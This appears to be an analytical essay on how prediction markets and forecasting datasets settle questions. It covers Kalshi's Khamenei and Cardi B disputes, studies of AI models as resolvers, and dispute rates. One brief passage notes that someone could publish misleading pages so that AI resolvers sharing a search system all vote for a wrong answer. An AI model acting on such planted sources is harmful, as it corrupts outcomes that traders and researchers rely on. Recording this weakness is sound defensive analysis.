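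Unclear cases go to Kalshi's Outcome Review Committee. DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)* describes it as a board committee that can make binding decisions, and reports that traders cannot appeal to an independent body. They can complain to the regulator or sue, and some have done both.

This arrangement removes the penalty that pushes UMA's voters towards the expected majority. Kalshi's staff can decide against what traders expect without losing a stake. But a forecaster has to predict how Kalshi will read its own terms, and Kalshi has commercial and legal reasons to prefer some readings.

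### Federal rules on which contracts to list

US law already requires exchanges to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation", as Cleary Gottlieb's *Prediction Markets for Those Who Don’t Predict (and Those Who Do)* notes. In March 2026 the CFTC asked exchanges to consult it before opening markets that might be vulnerable to manipulation or insider trading. In June it proposed a new rule in *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026). It approved the final version on 4 December, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026). The rule takes effect 60 days after its official publication.

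The final rule covers contracts on assassination, terrorism, war and gaming, and allows most sports contracts. In a letter that Sieroty quotes, a lawyer for Kalshi wrote that the rule favours sports contracts with "objective and verifiable settlement criteria". The rule treats contracts on injuries, referees' decisions or single actions by particular participants as contrary to the public interest. One person can easily control such an action, and it may be hard to classify. These provisions should reduce disputes by keeping some contracts off the exchange, but they don't specify what a resolver should do when a listed contract turns out to be unclear.

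### Settlement at a fraction of a dollar

Kalshi's Rule 6.3(c) lets it settle a market at the last traded price if it considers the outcome impossible to resolve, according to DeFi Rate. Individual contracts have similar provisions. The sports contract mentioned above pays the "last fair price" if organisers cancel a whole season before anyone can determine the result. A financial contract compares the returns on two assets, and if its formula requires division by zero, Kalshi determines the payouts under its rulebook.

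If the last price of Yes is 26 cents, each Yes contract pays 26 cents and each No contract pays 74. The two add up to a dollar, so the exchange pays out what the traders put in. Unlike with a refund, someone who bought Yes at 10 cents makes 16 cents, and someone who bought it at 60 cents loses 34.

The possibility of a fractional payout also changes what the price means. Suppose traders think a market will settle Yes with probability *y*, No with probability *n*, and at the last price with probability *a*, where the three add up to 1. If the price *V* holds steady until trading stops, a Yes contract is worth *y* + *aV*. Setting this equal to *V* gives *V* = *y*/(*y* + *n*), which is the probability of Yes given that the market settles Yes or No. The best forecast on a Metaculus question that might be annulled is conditional in the same way.

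Unlike Metaculus, Kalshi has to choose a price that determines real payments. If the last trade sets everyone's payout, a trader who expects a halt has a reason to move the price just before it. The word "fair" in some of Kalshi's terms lets the exchange ignore such a trade, but it also gives the exchange more discretion.

Neither Yes nor No accurately describes a fractional outcome, either. Kota's test questions come from KalshiBench, a collection of old Kalshi markets that labels every outcome Yes or No. Anyone building such a collection must leave out a market that settled at 26 cents or round it to No, although the exchange never declared No.

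### The death of Ali Khamenei

On 8 January 2026 Kalshi opened a market called "Ali Khamenei out as Supreme Leader?", with contracts for several deadlines. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February and killed Khamenei. He was therefore out as Supreme Leader before 1 March, the earliest disputed deadline, but Kalshi did not pay Yes holders $1 per contract.

The rules summary on the market's page said the answer was Yes if he "leaves office before March 1, 2026". The summary had no exception for death, according to the *Risch v Kalshi complaint* (2026), which two traders, Adam Risch and Yonatan Gliksman, filed in a federal court in California. Kalshi relied on a clause in the underlying rules, which its chief executive, Tarek Mansour, posted online. Under that clause, quoted in 404 Media's *With Iran War Kalshi and Polymarket Bet That the Depravity Economy*, Kalshi determines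 the payouts from the "last traded price (prior to the death)" if a leader "leaves solely because they have died".

Kalshi said it needed the clause to comply with US laws against markets that let people profit from death and assassination (Michigan Public, 2026). Such laws make sense because a contract that pays a dollar when a leader dies rewards anyone who can arrange the death or knows an attack is coming. Under the clause, the killing does not raise the payout.

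The clause works fully only if traders know about it. In the formula above, *y* is the chance that Khamenei leaves office alive before the deadline, *n* the chance that he is still in office at the deadline, and *a* the chance that he dies in office before the deadline. If these are 3%, 47% and 50%, the price should be 6 cents, even though he has a 53% chance of being gone by the deadline. Traders who haven't read the clause will pay up to 53 cents. This raises the last price before his death, so people who bought earlier still profit from the death.

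Prices that day suggest that some traders understood this. Gliksman bought contracts for the 1 March deadline at about 7 cents at 12:23 p.m. New York time and at about 6 cents at 2:51 p.m., when reports of the death were already circulating. Such low prices make sense if the sellers knew the contract would pay only a few cents rather than a dollar, though some may have doubted the reports. Kalshi announced on its own account that the odds of Khamenei's departure had "surged to 68%", presumably for a later deadline. Buyers at that price either counted his death as a Yes or thought he was likely to be forced out alive.

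### Which price counted

Even traders who had read the clause could not tell exactly what it would pay, because the last price before the death depends on the minute of the death, which outsiders learned only later. Michigan Public described the payout as the last price before the death "was confirmed", which is a different moment. Prediction Desk's newsletter *Kalshi faces Iran market backlash* gives 1:14 a.m. New York time as the time of the price Kalshi used. Kalshi stopped trading at about 2:59 p.m. If both times are right, people traded the contracts for almost 14 hours after the moment whose price Kalshi used to settle them.

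Kalshi announced the settlement at about 10:06 p.m. and e-mailed users that evening. It refunded fees and paid people who had bought before the death what it called the "last-traded fair price". People who had paid more than that after the death got their costs back. Holders of the same contract could therefore receive different amounts, so the market has no single payout to use as its label. InGame counted two clarifications and noted that the exchange absorbed losses.

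Risch held 1,365 Yes contracts across the March and April deadlines, which had cost him about $160 including fees. He would have received $1,365 if Kalshi had counted the death as leaving office.

Risch and Gliksman argue that death was the most foreseeable way for Khamenei to leave office, and that Kalshi promoted the market without adequately disclosing the clause. Their evidence on disclosure is fairly strong. Kalshi admitted in its e-mail that many users "did not have a full understanding of the rules", and Mansour promised to display such clauses more prominently. Their suggestion that the clause did not appear on the trading page at all when Risch first bought is weaker, because they allege it only "upon information and belief".

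They also present the settlement as a way for Kalshi to avoid paying its customers. But in such a market, most of the money that Yes holders did not receive goes to No holders, and Kalshi gave up fees and paid compensation. It would have saved money mainly if it had held No contracts itself. Its parent company owns a firm, Kalshi Trading, that trades on the exchange. That is a possible conflict of interest, like a UMA voter's bet, but it does not show that Kalshi chose the outcome to benefit the firm.

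The traders filed their suit on 5 March 2026 on behalf of everyone in the United States who held Yes contracts when trading stopped. They claim breach of contract, fraud, negligent misrepresentation and violations of California's consumer laws. Fox Business' *Prediction market Kalshi sued over $54M Iranian leader bets* called it a "$54 million class action lawsuit", using the trading volume across all deadlines rather than the damages. Truth in Advertising's *CATrends* lists a second suit over the same clause, *Golan v. KalshiEX*, as pending in New York. Neither case appears to have had a ruling by early December 2026.

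The event itself is hardly in doubt, since Khamenei was no longer Supreme Leader. The correct outcome was Yes under the summary but a fraction under the full terms, and a court may have to decide which of the two governed the bet.

Kalshi soon added the exception to its general rulebook. DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* describes a 2 March filing that amended Rule 6.3 to authorise settlement at the last price before a death whenever a contract's main subject dies before the contract expires. Kalshi may also halt trading if it reasonably believes a death has happened or is imminent, and the Outcome Review Committee can set a fair value if necessary. An early halt would prevent a repeat of the trading on 28 February. The time of death can still matter, but the committee now has explicit authority to replace a misleading last price.

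### Cardi B at the Super Bowl

Three weeks before Khamenei's death, Kalshi and Polymarket reached different outcomes on whether the rapper Cardi B had performed in the 2026 Super Bowl half-time show, which the singer Bad Bunny headlined. She danced on a pink porch with several other celebrities, but it was unclear whether she was singing, according to CBS News' *Dispute over Cardi B's Super Bowl cameo roils prediction markets*. The law firm Steptoe's *Its Not on the House the Risks of Ambiguity in Prediction Markets* adds that she appeared only briefly in the background and had no microphone, and puts trading on the question at about $57 million.

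Kalshi declared it ambiguous whether Cardi B had performed during the Super Bowl LX halftime show and settled at the last price before it paused trading. Polymarket paid holders of Yes, as Cohen reported in *Prop bet chaos as Kalshi calls Cardi B’s Super Bowl cameo* (2026). Accrue's page for that market, *Will Cardi B perform during the Super Bowl LX halftime show?*, also lists it as resolved at 100 cents for Yes.

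| | Kalshi | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Super Bowl half-time show, February 2026 | The same show |
| What she had to do | "Perform" | "Perform" |
| Who decides | Kalshi's staff, or a committee of its board | UMA's oracle, with a token vote if a dispute goes that far |
| Option if the outcome is unclear | Last traded price | Even split |
| Payout for Yes | 26 cents | $1 |
| Payout for No | 74 cents | Nothing |

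"Perform" is vague in much the same way as "suit". A dancer in a half-time show performs in the ordinary sense of the word, and Next Event Horizon's *Did Cardi B 'Perform' During The Super Bowl Halftime Show?* says that many rational people would conclude Cardi B had performed. But someone who bets that a rapper will perform at a concert may well mean that she will rap. A resolver could defend either answer unless the rules defined the word.

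The two exchanges asked the same headline question about the same televised event, but their contracts had different provisions for an unclear outcome. Their detailed rules could also have differed. A definition that required singing, or that counted any appearance on stage, would have turned one market into a different question, as the clause on death did to Kalshi's question about Khamenei. The pair is therefore good evidence that one event can receive two labels, but weaker evidence that two resolvers read the same rules differently.

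Kalshi never declared that Cardi B had not performed, so it did not directly contradict Polymarket. Traders set its price of 26 cents for Yes, and they were still exchanging millions of dollars more than half an hour after the show, when they had all been able to watch her dance. Much of the remaining uncertainty was about how Kalshi would apply its rules, so the final price was largely a forecast of Kalshi's decision. Kalshi then settled the market at that price instead of making the decision itself.

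One trader who had bet on Yes complained to the CFTC that Kalshi broke federal law in how it settled the contract, and asked for $3,700, according to Black Enterprise's *'Am I the Drama?', Cardi B, Guinness Record, Drone Album Deliveries*.

### One event, two resolvers

Comparing two markets on the same event can show how much an outcome depended on the resolver rather than the event, which a single Yes outcome can't show. Both exchanges were judging what Cardi B did, so any difference between their outcomes must come from the rules, the evidence available at the time of the decision, or the people who decided. If the rules and evidence were also the same, the difference must come from the people who decided.

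Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that dancing on stage counts as performing and gives that probability in both markets. On the 0-to-1 Brier score, the forecast scores 0.01 against Polymarket's Yes. Against Kalshi's payout, it scores 0.41 if a researcher enters the payout as an outcome of 0.26, and 0.81 if the researcher rounds it to No. The forecaster would have to give different probabilities for the same dance to do well in both markets. This contrast could also help test whether a feature inside an AI model tracks what happened or how it was judged.

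The Metaculus and Insight questions about Russian troops in Kyiv were a similar pair, but they differed in their forecasts, while the Cardi B pair differed in its outcomes. Such pairs need careful selection. Disputes usually attract more attention than agreement, such as two exchanges reporting the same election winner, so a collection of famous pairs would greatly exaggerate how often resolvers disagree.

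## AI systems as resolvers

A language model has no tokens to lose and no bet on the outcome, and it can resolve more than a thousand questions in a week. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) found that careful manual resolution took an average of 13 minutes per question, even with AI help. Researchers who need thousands of questions resolved therefore have a good reason to use a model. Three studies from 2026 measured how well models do this, but each compared the models' answers with a different standard.

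### How the models reached their verdicts

Bosse and colleagues at FutureSearch, a company that builds AI research agents, used a system that drafted 14,073 questions, mostly from news articles. Other agents discarded any that looked trivial, ambiguous or hard to resolve. The remaining 1,499 questions covered events due by the end of 2025, from drug approvals to hurricanes. In January 2026, three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro searched the web for each answer, with instructions to be "extremely literal" about the criteria. If they disagreed, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 decided. The system resolved 436 questions Yes and 1,058 No, and annulled five.

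To test reasoning separately from searching, Kota gave three models the same sources, up to ten for each of 1,189 old Kalshi questions, which a search engine had collected. The models were GPT-5 nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, although the results tables list GPT-4o instead of GPT-5 nano. In one set-up, the models answered separately and then voted, with more confident votes counting for more. In the other, each model read the others' reasoning and could change its answer before the vote.

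Wen and colleagues chose harder cases, 259 Polymarket markets that had been disputed and then resolved. They told five models to search the web for information from before UMA's decision and to apply the market's rules. They ran each model three times and used its majority answer.

### What the accuracy figures measure

| Study | Questions | Compared with | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosse and colleagues | 100 of 1,499 generated questions | One expert's resolutions | 96% |
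| Kota | 1,189 Kalshi questions | Kalshi's verdicts | 83.43% |
| Wen and colleagues | 259 disputed Polymarket markets | UMA's verdicts | 89.58% |

The expert who checked the 100 questions for Bosse and colleagues found four errors. Two questions, one resolved Yes and one resolved No, should have had the opposite answer, and two others should have been annulled. The study estimates the error rate at 4.9% because its statistical method in effect adds one imaginary error and one imaginary success, giving 5 out of 102. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be from 1.6% to 9.8%.

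This is the only one of the three comparisons in which someone went back to the criteria and the evidence, but it still depends on one expert's reading. Other forecasters rated 149 of the questions and considered 12 ambiguous or otherwise flawed, so a second expert might have disagreed with the first about a few answers.

Kota scored the models against Kalshi's own verdicts, so a model that interpreted a vague rule better than Kalshi's staff would lose a point. But most of the errors the study describes concern facts that anyone could look up, such as the level of a stock index, so it is reasonable to attribute most of the gap to the models' errors. The models were also small or old by the time the study appeared in May 2026, and newer ones would probably do better.

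In disputed markets, it is much less clear whether the model or the voters made the mistake. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with UMA in 232 of the 259 cases, Qwen Max in 231 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 228. The lowest score was 185, for a version of GPT-4o built for web search. Wen and colleagues call UMA's verdicts the ground truth, but they don't examine the 27 cases in which DeepSeek gave a different answer. If each of those cases had a correct answer of Yes or No, DeepSeek was more accurate than the token holders if it was right in at least 14 of them. The other 232 make no difference, because the model and the voters gave the same answer. Some of the 27 may resemble the suit market, where it is doubtful that a correct answer existed.

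A model may also agree with UMA because it predicted the vote. By the time a dispute reaches the voters, the web may already contain Polymarket's clarification, the traders' arguments and the market price. In the suit dispute, for example, a model could have answered No because the price of Yes was low, without judging the jacket. The date limit was an instruction to the models, so a model that ignored it could have found reports of the verdict. The study doesn't report how many of the 259 markets ended No. If 80% did, a program that always answered No would have scored 80%.

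The models did far worse at predicting disputes from the rules alone. Even the best model, which scored 57%, missed two thirds of the disputed markets. GPT-4o scored 40%, which is worse than guessing.

According to The Paypers, Kalshi nevertheless uses an AI agent called Harrison to review draft contracts and flag weak wording before a market opens. This could be useful because an agent can identify that "perform" needs a definition even if it can't predict that a rapper will dance but not sing at the Super Bowl.

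### When missing evidence becomes a No

Kota describes several kinds of error, with an example of each. In the following four, Kalshi's verdict was Yes and all three models answered No:

- **Missing sources:** The question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live* in its 51st season. The search returned ten sources about the season's hosts, and none mentioned him.
- **Confusion about time:** The question was whether the S&P 500 stock index would rise above 6,699.99 between March 2025 and January 2026. The search found only forecasts from 2023 and 2024.
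- **Invention:** The question was whether the word "Star" appeared in the lyrics of a Taylor Swift album. One model decided that "Star" was a performer, and the other two reported that the word was absent.
- **Shared bias:** The question was whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid. The sources implied cuts of about $825 billion, but none said that a bill had become law.

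The causes differ, but in each case at least two of the models found no proof of a Yes and therefore answered No. They had to answer Yes or No, with no option for insufficient evidence. Kota suggests letting them abstain. UMA's experimental AI resolver, the Optimistic Truth Bot, already has a "too early" option for such cases.

The stronger models in Bosse and colleagues' system had similar trouble. One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list under either of two executive orders. The Gemini agents got it wrong because they treated a lack of search results as evidence that nothing had been added. A lack of reports is good evidence that a major event, such as a US attack on Greenland, has not happened, but few journalists write about five names being added to a sanctions list. Most agents also struggled with sites that require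 filling in a search form, which made it hard for them to check the database directly.

These examples suggest that AI resolvers lean towards No when an event gets little coverage. They don't show how strong the tendency is, and the expert found one wrong Yes and one wrong No.

AI resolvers also rarely annul questions that cannot be resolved. Three of the 100 questions in the expert's sample needed annulling because their data sources were unavailable, in one case because of the US government shutdown. The system identified one of the three. If 3% of the full set needed annulling, the system should have annulled about 45 questions, but it annulled five.

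Opus made all five annulments, and the three Gemini agents on their own would have made none. Bosse and colleagues attribute this to Gemini's tendency to accept search snippets without checking whether the criteria allow the source. For example, one question asked whether the US transport department would list any road safety grants on its website between two dates. Gemini resolved the question from the current page because it had last been updated between those dates. Depending on its instructions, Opus either found archived copies of the page or concluded that it couldn't verify the answer. The published instructions may also have contributed, because they allow only Yes or No verdicts.

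A low annulment rate in a set of AI-resolved questions may therefore mean only that the resolver answered questions it should have left alone.

Accuracy also depends heavily on how easily a search engine can find the answer. In Kota's test, the weighted vote was right on 92.9% of sports questions but only 66.1% of cryptocurrency questions. The price of Bitcoin at a given minute is about as clear a fact as a football score, but a web search tends to return commentary, forecasts and prices from other days. A direct connection to a price database would work better. Human moderators have the opposite difficulty, because they can easily look up a price but find it harder to decide whether an outfit is a suit.

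### Errors that several models share

Combining several resolvers should remove many errors if they make different mistakes. Suppose three models are each right with probability *p* and their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three or exactly two are right, which has probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). If *p* is 82%, the majority is right about 91% of the time.

Kota's three models were each right 81 to 82% of the time, but their majority vote reached only 82.93%. Weighting the votes by confidence raised this to 83.43%, just 12 more correct answers than the best single model. Voting helped little because the models tended to fail on the same questions. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means the models fail on exactly the same questions. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of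 the time.

The overlap in errors is clearest in the unanimous answers. All three models agreed on 978 questions and were wrong on about 114 of them. If their errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong on only about seven. These shared mistakes make up more than half of the majority vote's errors, and no voting rule can correct them. Some of the overlap comes from the test's design, which had all three models read the same ten sources. Models that searched for themselves might share fewer errors, although they would often find the same pages.

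Confidence helps identify doubtful answers. On 563 questions, or 47% of the total, the models were unanimous with average confidence at or above the median of 0.91, and they were right on 97.87% of these. When they agreed with less confidence, they were right 75% of the time, and when they split two to one, the majority was right only 58% of the time. An exchange could therefore let models settle the first group and send the rest to people. Accuracy should be somewhat lower on new questions, because the cutoff was chosen and tested on the same data. About 12 of the 563 answers were wrong, and neither a split vote nor low confidence would have revealed them.

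Debate seemed to reduce accuracy, which fell to 76.11%. Kota attributes this to "persuasive error propagation", in which a confident but mistaken model leads the others to abandon correct answers. The study's own counts do not support this explanation. The three models gave 3,567 answers in the first round and changed only 88 of them after reading one another's arguments. Of those changes, 45 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one and 43 did the reverse. A net loss of two answers cannot account for a drop of about seven percentage points.

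Most of the drop in accuracy must have happened before the models read any arguments, because when they agreed in the first round of the debate set-up, they were right 80% of the time, compared with 88% for unanimous answers in the other set-up. The debate used different prompts, which may be the cause. The experiment shows that debate rarely changed the models' answers, but it provides little evidence about whether debate harms accuracy.

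In Bosse and colleagues' system, the three main resolvers were all copies of Gemini 3 Pro. The two copies with identical prompts disagreed with each other on 70 questions, and each disagreed with the differently prompted copy on 100 or more. The system used Opus only for the 131 questions on which the three copies were not unanimous. No other model checked the remaining 1,368 verdicts, 91% of the total, so any mistake that all three copies made entered the labels uncorrected.

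### AI-resolved labels in forecasting research

Bosse and colleagues used their labels to rank AI forecasters on the 0-to-1 version of the Brier score, where lower is better. Gemini 3 Pro came first with 0.134, ahead of GPT-5 with 0.149. Gemini had also produced most of the labels, so an error it made in both labelling and forecasting could have improved its score.

A rough calculation suggests that this did not decide the ranking. The expert found wrong Yes or No labels on 2% of the sample. Suppose that on such questions Gemini gave the wrong answer a probability of 60% and GPT-5 gave it 40%. Gemini's score would then be better by 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20 on each of those questions and by 0.004 on average over the whole set, about a quarter of the gap between the two models. The effect would be more serious if the forecasters were more closely matched or the resolver made more mistakes.

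A model trained on AI-resolved questions could learn the resolver's tendencies. Turtel and colleagues trained a Qwen model only on Gemini 2.5 Flash's confident verdicts. Kota's results suggest that such a filter removes many wrong labels but keeps the confident mistakes. Using a resolver from another company also gives only partial protection, because Kota found correlated errors between models from three different developers.

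There is some evidence that the Qwen model learned to do more than imitate Gemini. Its Brier score improved by 0.045 on new questions that Gemini had resolved and by 0.068 on questions from Metaculus. If it had mainly learned to imitate Gemini, it should have improved more on the questions Gemini resolved. The two sets differ in subject and difficulty, so the comparison is only suggestive. Turtel and colleagues acknowledge that automated resolution "may introduce biases or coverage gaps".

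Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, avoided searching for evidence by having a language model write questions from news articles that already contained the answers. One question asked who would become Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. A second model rejected 60% of the candidate questions, most often because the article did not clearly support the answer. Further filtering left 52,183 questions for training.

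With this method, a lack of coverage can't produce a false No, because every question begins with something a journalist reported. But any mistake in the article carries over into the label, and unreported events never become questions. Chandak and colleagues also used a model to judge whether a forecaster's answer meant the same as the one in the article, and manual checks found it right at least 95% of the time. This figure measures only how well the model compared the two answers, not whether the article was correct.

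Other research in 2026 relied on the verdicts of prediction markets. *AlphaBet*, by Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), trained a model on 1,028 Polymarket events, with forecasts on several dates before each one resolved. Each event had about four forecasts on average, all scored against the same verdict, so a wrong verdict would have entered the training about four times. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) drew 3,000 test questions from more than 600,000 resolved Polymarket markets and used their settlements as labels.

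Market verdicts don't have the particular weaknesses of an AI resolver, but people sometimes overstate their independence. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes Polymarket's resolutions as "independent of any judge, curator, or evaluator", which is wrong for any market that UMA's token holders decide. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) handles this more carefully. It excludes a Kalshi market on AI rankings because different rankings can disagree on the same day, which would leave the outcome to Kalshi's choice of source.

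### A resolver like the model under study

Predicting UMA's mistakes requires some knowledge of token holders, precedents and clarifications. An AI resolver's mistakes may be much easier for a similar model to predict, because the model only has to predict the answer it would give itself after a web search.

In the sanctions list question, a capable model might assign a 90% probability to the Treasury adding the five names and also predict that few news sites will report it. An AI resolver then searches the web, finds nothing and enters No. The label records what a language model would conclude from the search results, and the model under study could have predicted both that conclusion and the event. Adding more AI resolvers might not fix the label, because they could all make the same mistake.

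The resemblance can also hide errors from the people who check the labels. If researchers use another language model to audit the verdicts, they can mistake its agreement for independent confirmation. In Kota's test, three models from different developers agreed on a wrong answer about 16 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Having a person check the sanctions database is more reliable and takes perhaps 13 minutes.

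a16z crypto, an investment firm, describes a proposal that would make the model's conclusion the official outcome. The creator of a market would choose a particular version of a language model and a prompt, and record both on the blockchain before trading opened. Everybody could inspect them in advance, and nobody could change the resolver after people had bet. This would prevent late changes to the prompt and votes by people with money on the outcome. Traders would still be betting on what the chosen model will output, however, and they could run the same model themselves to find out how it handles silence, vague words and unreliable sources.

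Someone who wanted to change the verdict could also publish misleading pages for the model to find. Kota warns that when several models share one search system, a planted source reaches all of them, so they could all vote for the same wrong answer.

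## What the cases share and how often verdicts fail

Administrators, token holders, an exchange's staff and language models have all given doubtful answers in the cases so far. The table compares these cases. An event counts as clear if people now broadly agree on what happened, regardless of what they knew when the question resolved.

| Case | Who decided | What was unclear | Was the event clear? | Did the verdict match it? | Label |
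|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian troops in Kyiv | Metaculus administrators | The evidence, and perhaps the word "troops" | No | No verdict | Ambiguous |
| AI better than human forecasters | Metaculus administrators | Probably the words "better" and "humans" | No | No verdict | Annulled |
| Starbucks by chatbot | Metaculus administrators | Probably an assumption about what AI ordering would look like | Yes, but not whether it counted | No verdict | Annulled |
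| Zelensky's suit | UMA's token holders | The word "suit" | The clothes were, the word was not | Impossible to say | No |
| Strategy's Bitcoin sale | UMA's token holders, after Polymarket's clarification | Which date counted | Yes | No | No |
| Ukraine minerals deal | UMA's token holders | The word "agree" | Mostly | Probably not | Yes |
| Myrnohrad intersection | UMA's oracle | The source, after an unauthorised edit | Mostly | Almost certainly not | Yes |
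| Khamenei out of office | Kalshi | An exception for death | Yes | Only in part | A fraction of a dollar |
| Cardi B's performance | Kalshi | The word "perform" | The dance was, the word was not | Impossible to say | 26 cents |
| Cardi B's performance | UMA's oracle | The word "perform" | The dance was, the word was not | Impossible to say | Yes |
| Glen Powell as host | Three language models in a test | The source, because a search missed the news | Yes | No | No |

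The last column does not show the problems in the other columns. Zelensky's suit and Strategy's sale are both labeled No, although the suit is a borderline case and the sale took place.

### Four kinds of gap

Sometimes the verdict is wrong even though the fact is clear, as in the Glen Powell case. The minerals verdict was probably wrong in this way too, since the two governments had agreed only to conclude a deal soon. The Myrnohrad verdict was as well, if the rule about temporary map errors covers an unapproved overnight edit.

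In other cases the fact is clear but the criteria depend on something else. Khamenei was out of office, but Kalshi's full terms made the payout depend on a price from before his death. The North Korean missile flew, but the question required the US Department of Defense to confirm it. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) describes a more ordinary example, two markets on New York's highest temperature. Kalshi uses the weather station in Central Park and Polymarket uses the one at LaGuardia Airport, and the two often record different temperatures. Both exchanges can therefore apply their rules correctly and still give different answers for the same day.

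A fact can also exist without anyone knowing it, such as the number of Russian soldiers in Kyiv on 26 February 2022 or the US unemployment rate for October 2025.

Finally, a question may have no answer until somebody chooses one, even when all the facts are known. This happened with the questions about Zelensky's jacket and Cardi B's dance. The annulled Metaculus questions on Starbucks and AI forecasters are similar if their criteria could be read in several ways.

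Tetlock's clairvoyant helps separate cases where evidence is missing from cases where there is no answer to find. A clairvoyant could count the soldiers in Kyiv, but would learn nothing about the jacket beyond what a good photograph shows.

The Strategy market is harder to classify. The verdict was wrong if judged by the date of the sale, but right if judged by the date of public confirmation, which Polymarket chose afterwards. A platform that can interpret its own rules late can therefore turn an apparent mistake into the correct answer to a different question. Liu and colleagues list both the Strategy and suit markets as ambiguous, meaning that they may have no unique correct outcome. This is reasonable for the suit market, but in the Strategy market only the rule was in doubt.

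### Hart's scorer

In chapter VII of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguishes between final and infallible decisions, a distinction that fits these cases well. He imagines a game whose players at first keep score themselves and later appoint an official scorer. The scorer's rulings are final, but the scorer's job is to apply the same scoring rule the players used before. A mistaken ruling therefore counts in the game as much as a correct one, even though it is still mistaken.

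Hart contrasts this with a game he calls "scorer's discretion", whose only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses, so no ruling can be wrong. Spectators of the ordinary game can work out the score by applying the scoring rule to what happened on the field, but in scorer's discretion they can only guess what the scorer will choose. Hart uses the contrast to argue against the view that the law is simply what the courts say it is.

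Most forecasting questions are meant to work like the ordinary game. Nechepurenko calls an outcome on Polymarket "oracle-final" when nobody can change it through the usual challenges, and adds that this is not a claim about "metaphysical truth". The minerals verdict was final in this sense but probably false. A few questions are designed as scorer's discretion, such as those Parallel Forecast proposed about an evaluator's future opinion.

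The same question can be either game, depending on what happens. Hart thought that general rules have a core of settled meaning and an uncertain margin where an official has to choose, a feature of language he called open texture. If Zelensky had worn a fleece to The Hague, a verdict of Yes would have been a mistake. His actual outfit fell in the margin, so UMA's voters created the outcome instead of reporting one. Nobody could have known when the first market opened, in April 2025, whether the voters would have to do this.

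Hart also noticed that a game stays the same game despite some bad rulings, but gradually becomes a different one if the scorer ignores the rule often enough. UMA's penalty for voting against the majority makes such a change more likely.

### Whether a borderline case has a hidden answer

Philosophers disagree about whether there is a fact of the matter in cases such as the suit. Epistemicists, most prominently Timothy Williamson, hold that a vague word has an exact boundary that nobody can discover. On this view, UMA's verdict was either right or wrong, and the suit question, like the one about soldiers in Kyiv, has an unknown answer. Supervaluationists, following Kit Fine, consider all the acceptable ways of making the word precise. Zelensky's outfit is a suit on some of them and not on others, so they conclude that the claim that he wore one is neither true nor false. Degree theorists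 allow the claim to be partly true. Contextualists think the boundary depends on the conversation, so a tailor and a trader might use the word differently and both be right.

These theories differ less than they seem to for someone who wants to use the label. On every account, more evidence would not show that No was the correct answer, because even the hidden fact that epistemicists believe in is one no investigation could find. Even if degree theory justifies paying out a fraction of a dollar, it does not support Kalshi's 26 cents, which came from the last trades and did not measure how far Cardi B had performed.

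### Counts of disputes and annulments

The famous cases are a poor guide to how common these gaps are, because people rarely remember the thousands of questions, such as football scores, that were settled without argument. Several studies have counted disputes more systematically. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) links Polymarket's markets to their trades and to the oracle's records. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (Mahrous, 2026) examines 802,863 resolved Polymarket markets. The table lists their counts with others, including figures for annulled questions.

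| Outcome | Number | Out of | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes on Polymarket, to November 2025 | 1,604 | 159,447 proposals | 1.0% | Nechepurenko |
| Disputes on Polymarket, to August 2026 | 4,334 | 2,123,464 proposals | 0.2% | Jia and colleagues |
| Disputed markets | 2,358 | Markets settled through UMA | Under 1% | Jia and colleagues |
| Disputed markets, to May 2026 | 1,634 | 529,408 markets with an oracle log | 0.31% | Mahrous |
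| Disputed events, to October 2025 | 558 | 140,582 events | 0.4% | Wen and colleagues |
| Even splits, void markets and similar endings | 3,491 | 802,863 resolved markets | 0.4% | Mahrous |
| Annulled questions on Metaculus | Not given | Not given | About 8% | Bosse and colleagues |
| Machine-written questions that needed annulment | 3 | 100 that an expert checked | 3.9% (estimate) | Bosse and colleagues |

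Some of the differences come from the units. One market can have several proposals and several disputes, so the share of proposals that are disputed can differ from the share of markets. Mahrous could look for disputes only in the markets with an oracle log, which are about two thirds of the total. Most of the markets without a log are older.

The largest difference is between the dispute rates of 1.0% in the earlier count and 0.2% in the later one. Disputes rose less than threefold between the two counts, while proposals rose about thirteenfold. Polymarket had added many routine markets in the meantime, and 74% of those in Mahrous' sample date from 2026. Markets that rely on a sports league or official make up 40% of the markets with a log, and traders disputed only 0.15% of them. The restriction to approved proposers probably lowered the rate too. The fall in the rate therefore does not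 mean that UMA's voters became five times better at judging disputed outcomes.

The share of proposals that reach a vote is also roughly 0.2%, but this figure is less certain. Liu and colleagues collected 3,323 UMA votes from before June 2026, or 0.16% of the proposals that Jia and colleagues counted three months later. Some of these votes may be on questions from UMA users other than Polymarket. A first dispute on Polymarket normally just resets the request, so votes on its markets should be considerably rarer than disputes.

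Dispute rates varied widely between kinds of market. Traders disputed 0.08% of markets that used a price feed on the blockchain, 1.01% of those with no identifiable source, and 1.64% of those on whether a public figure or outlet would mention a particular word. The highest rate, 3.79%, was for markets that relied on entertainment sources such as box-office trackers, but it is based on only 18 disputes in 475 markets.

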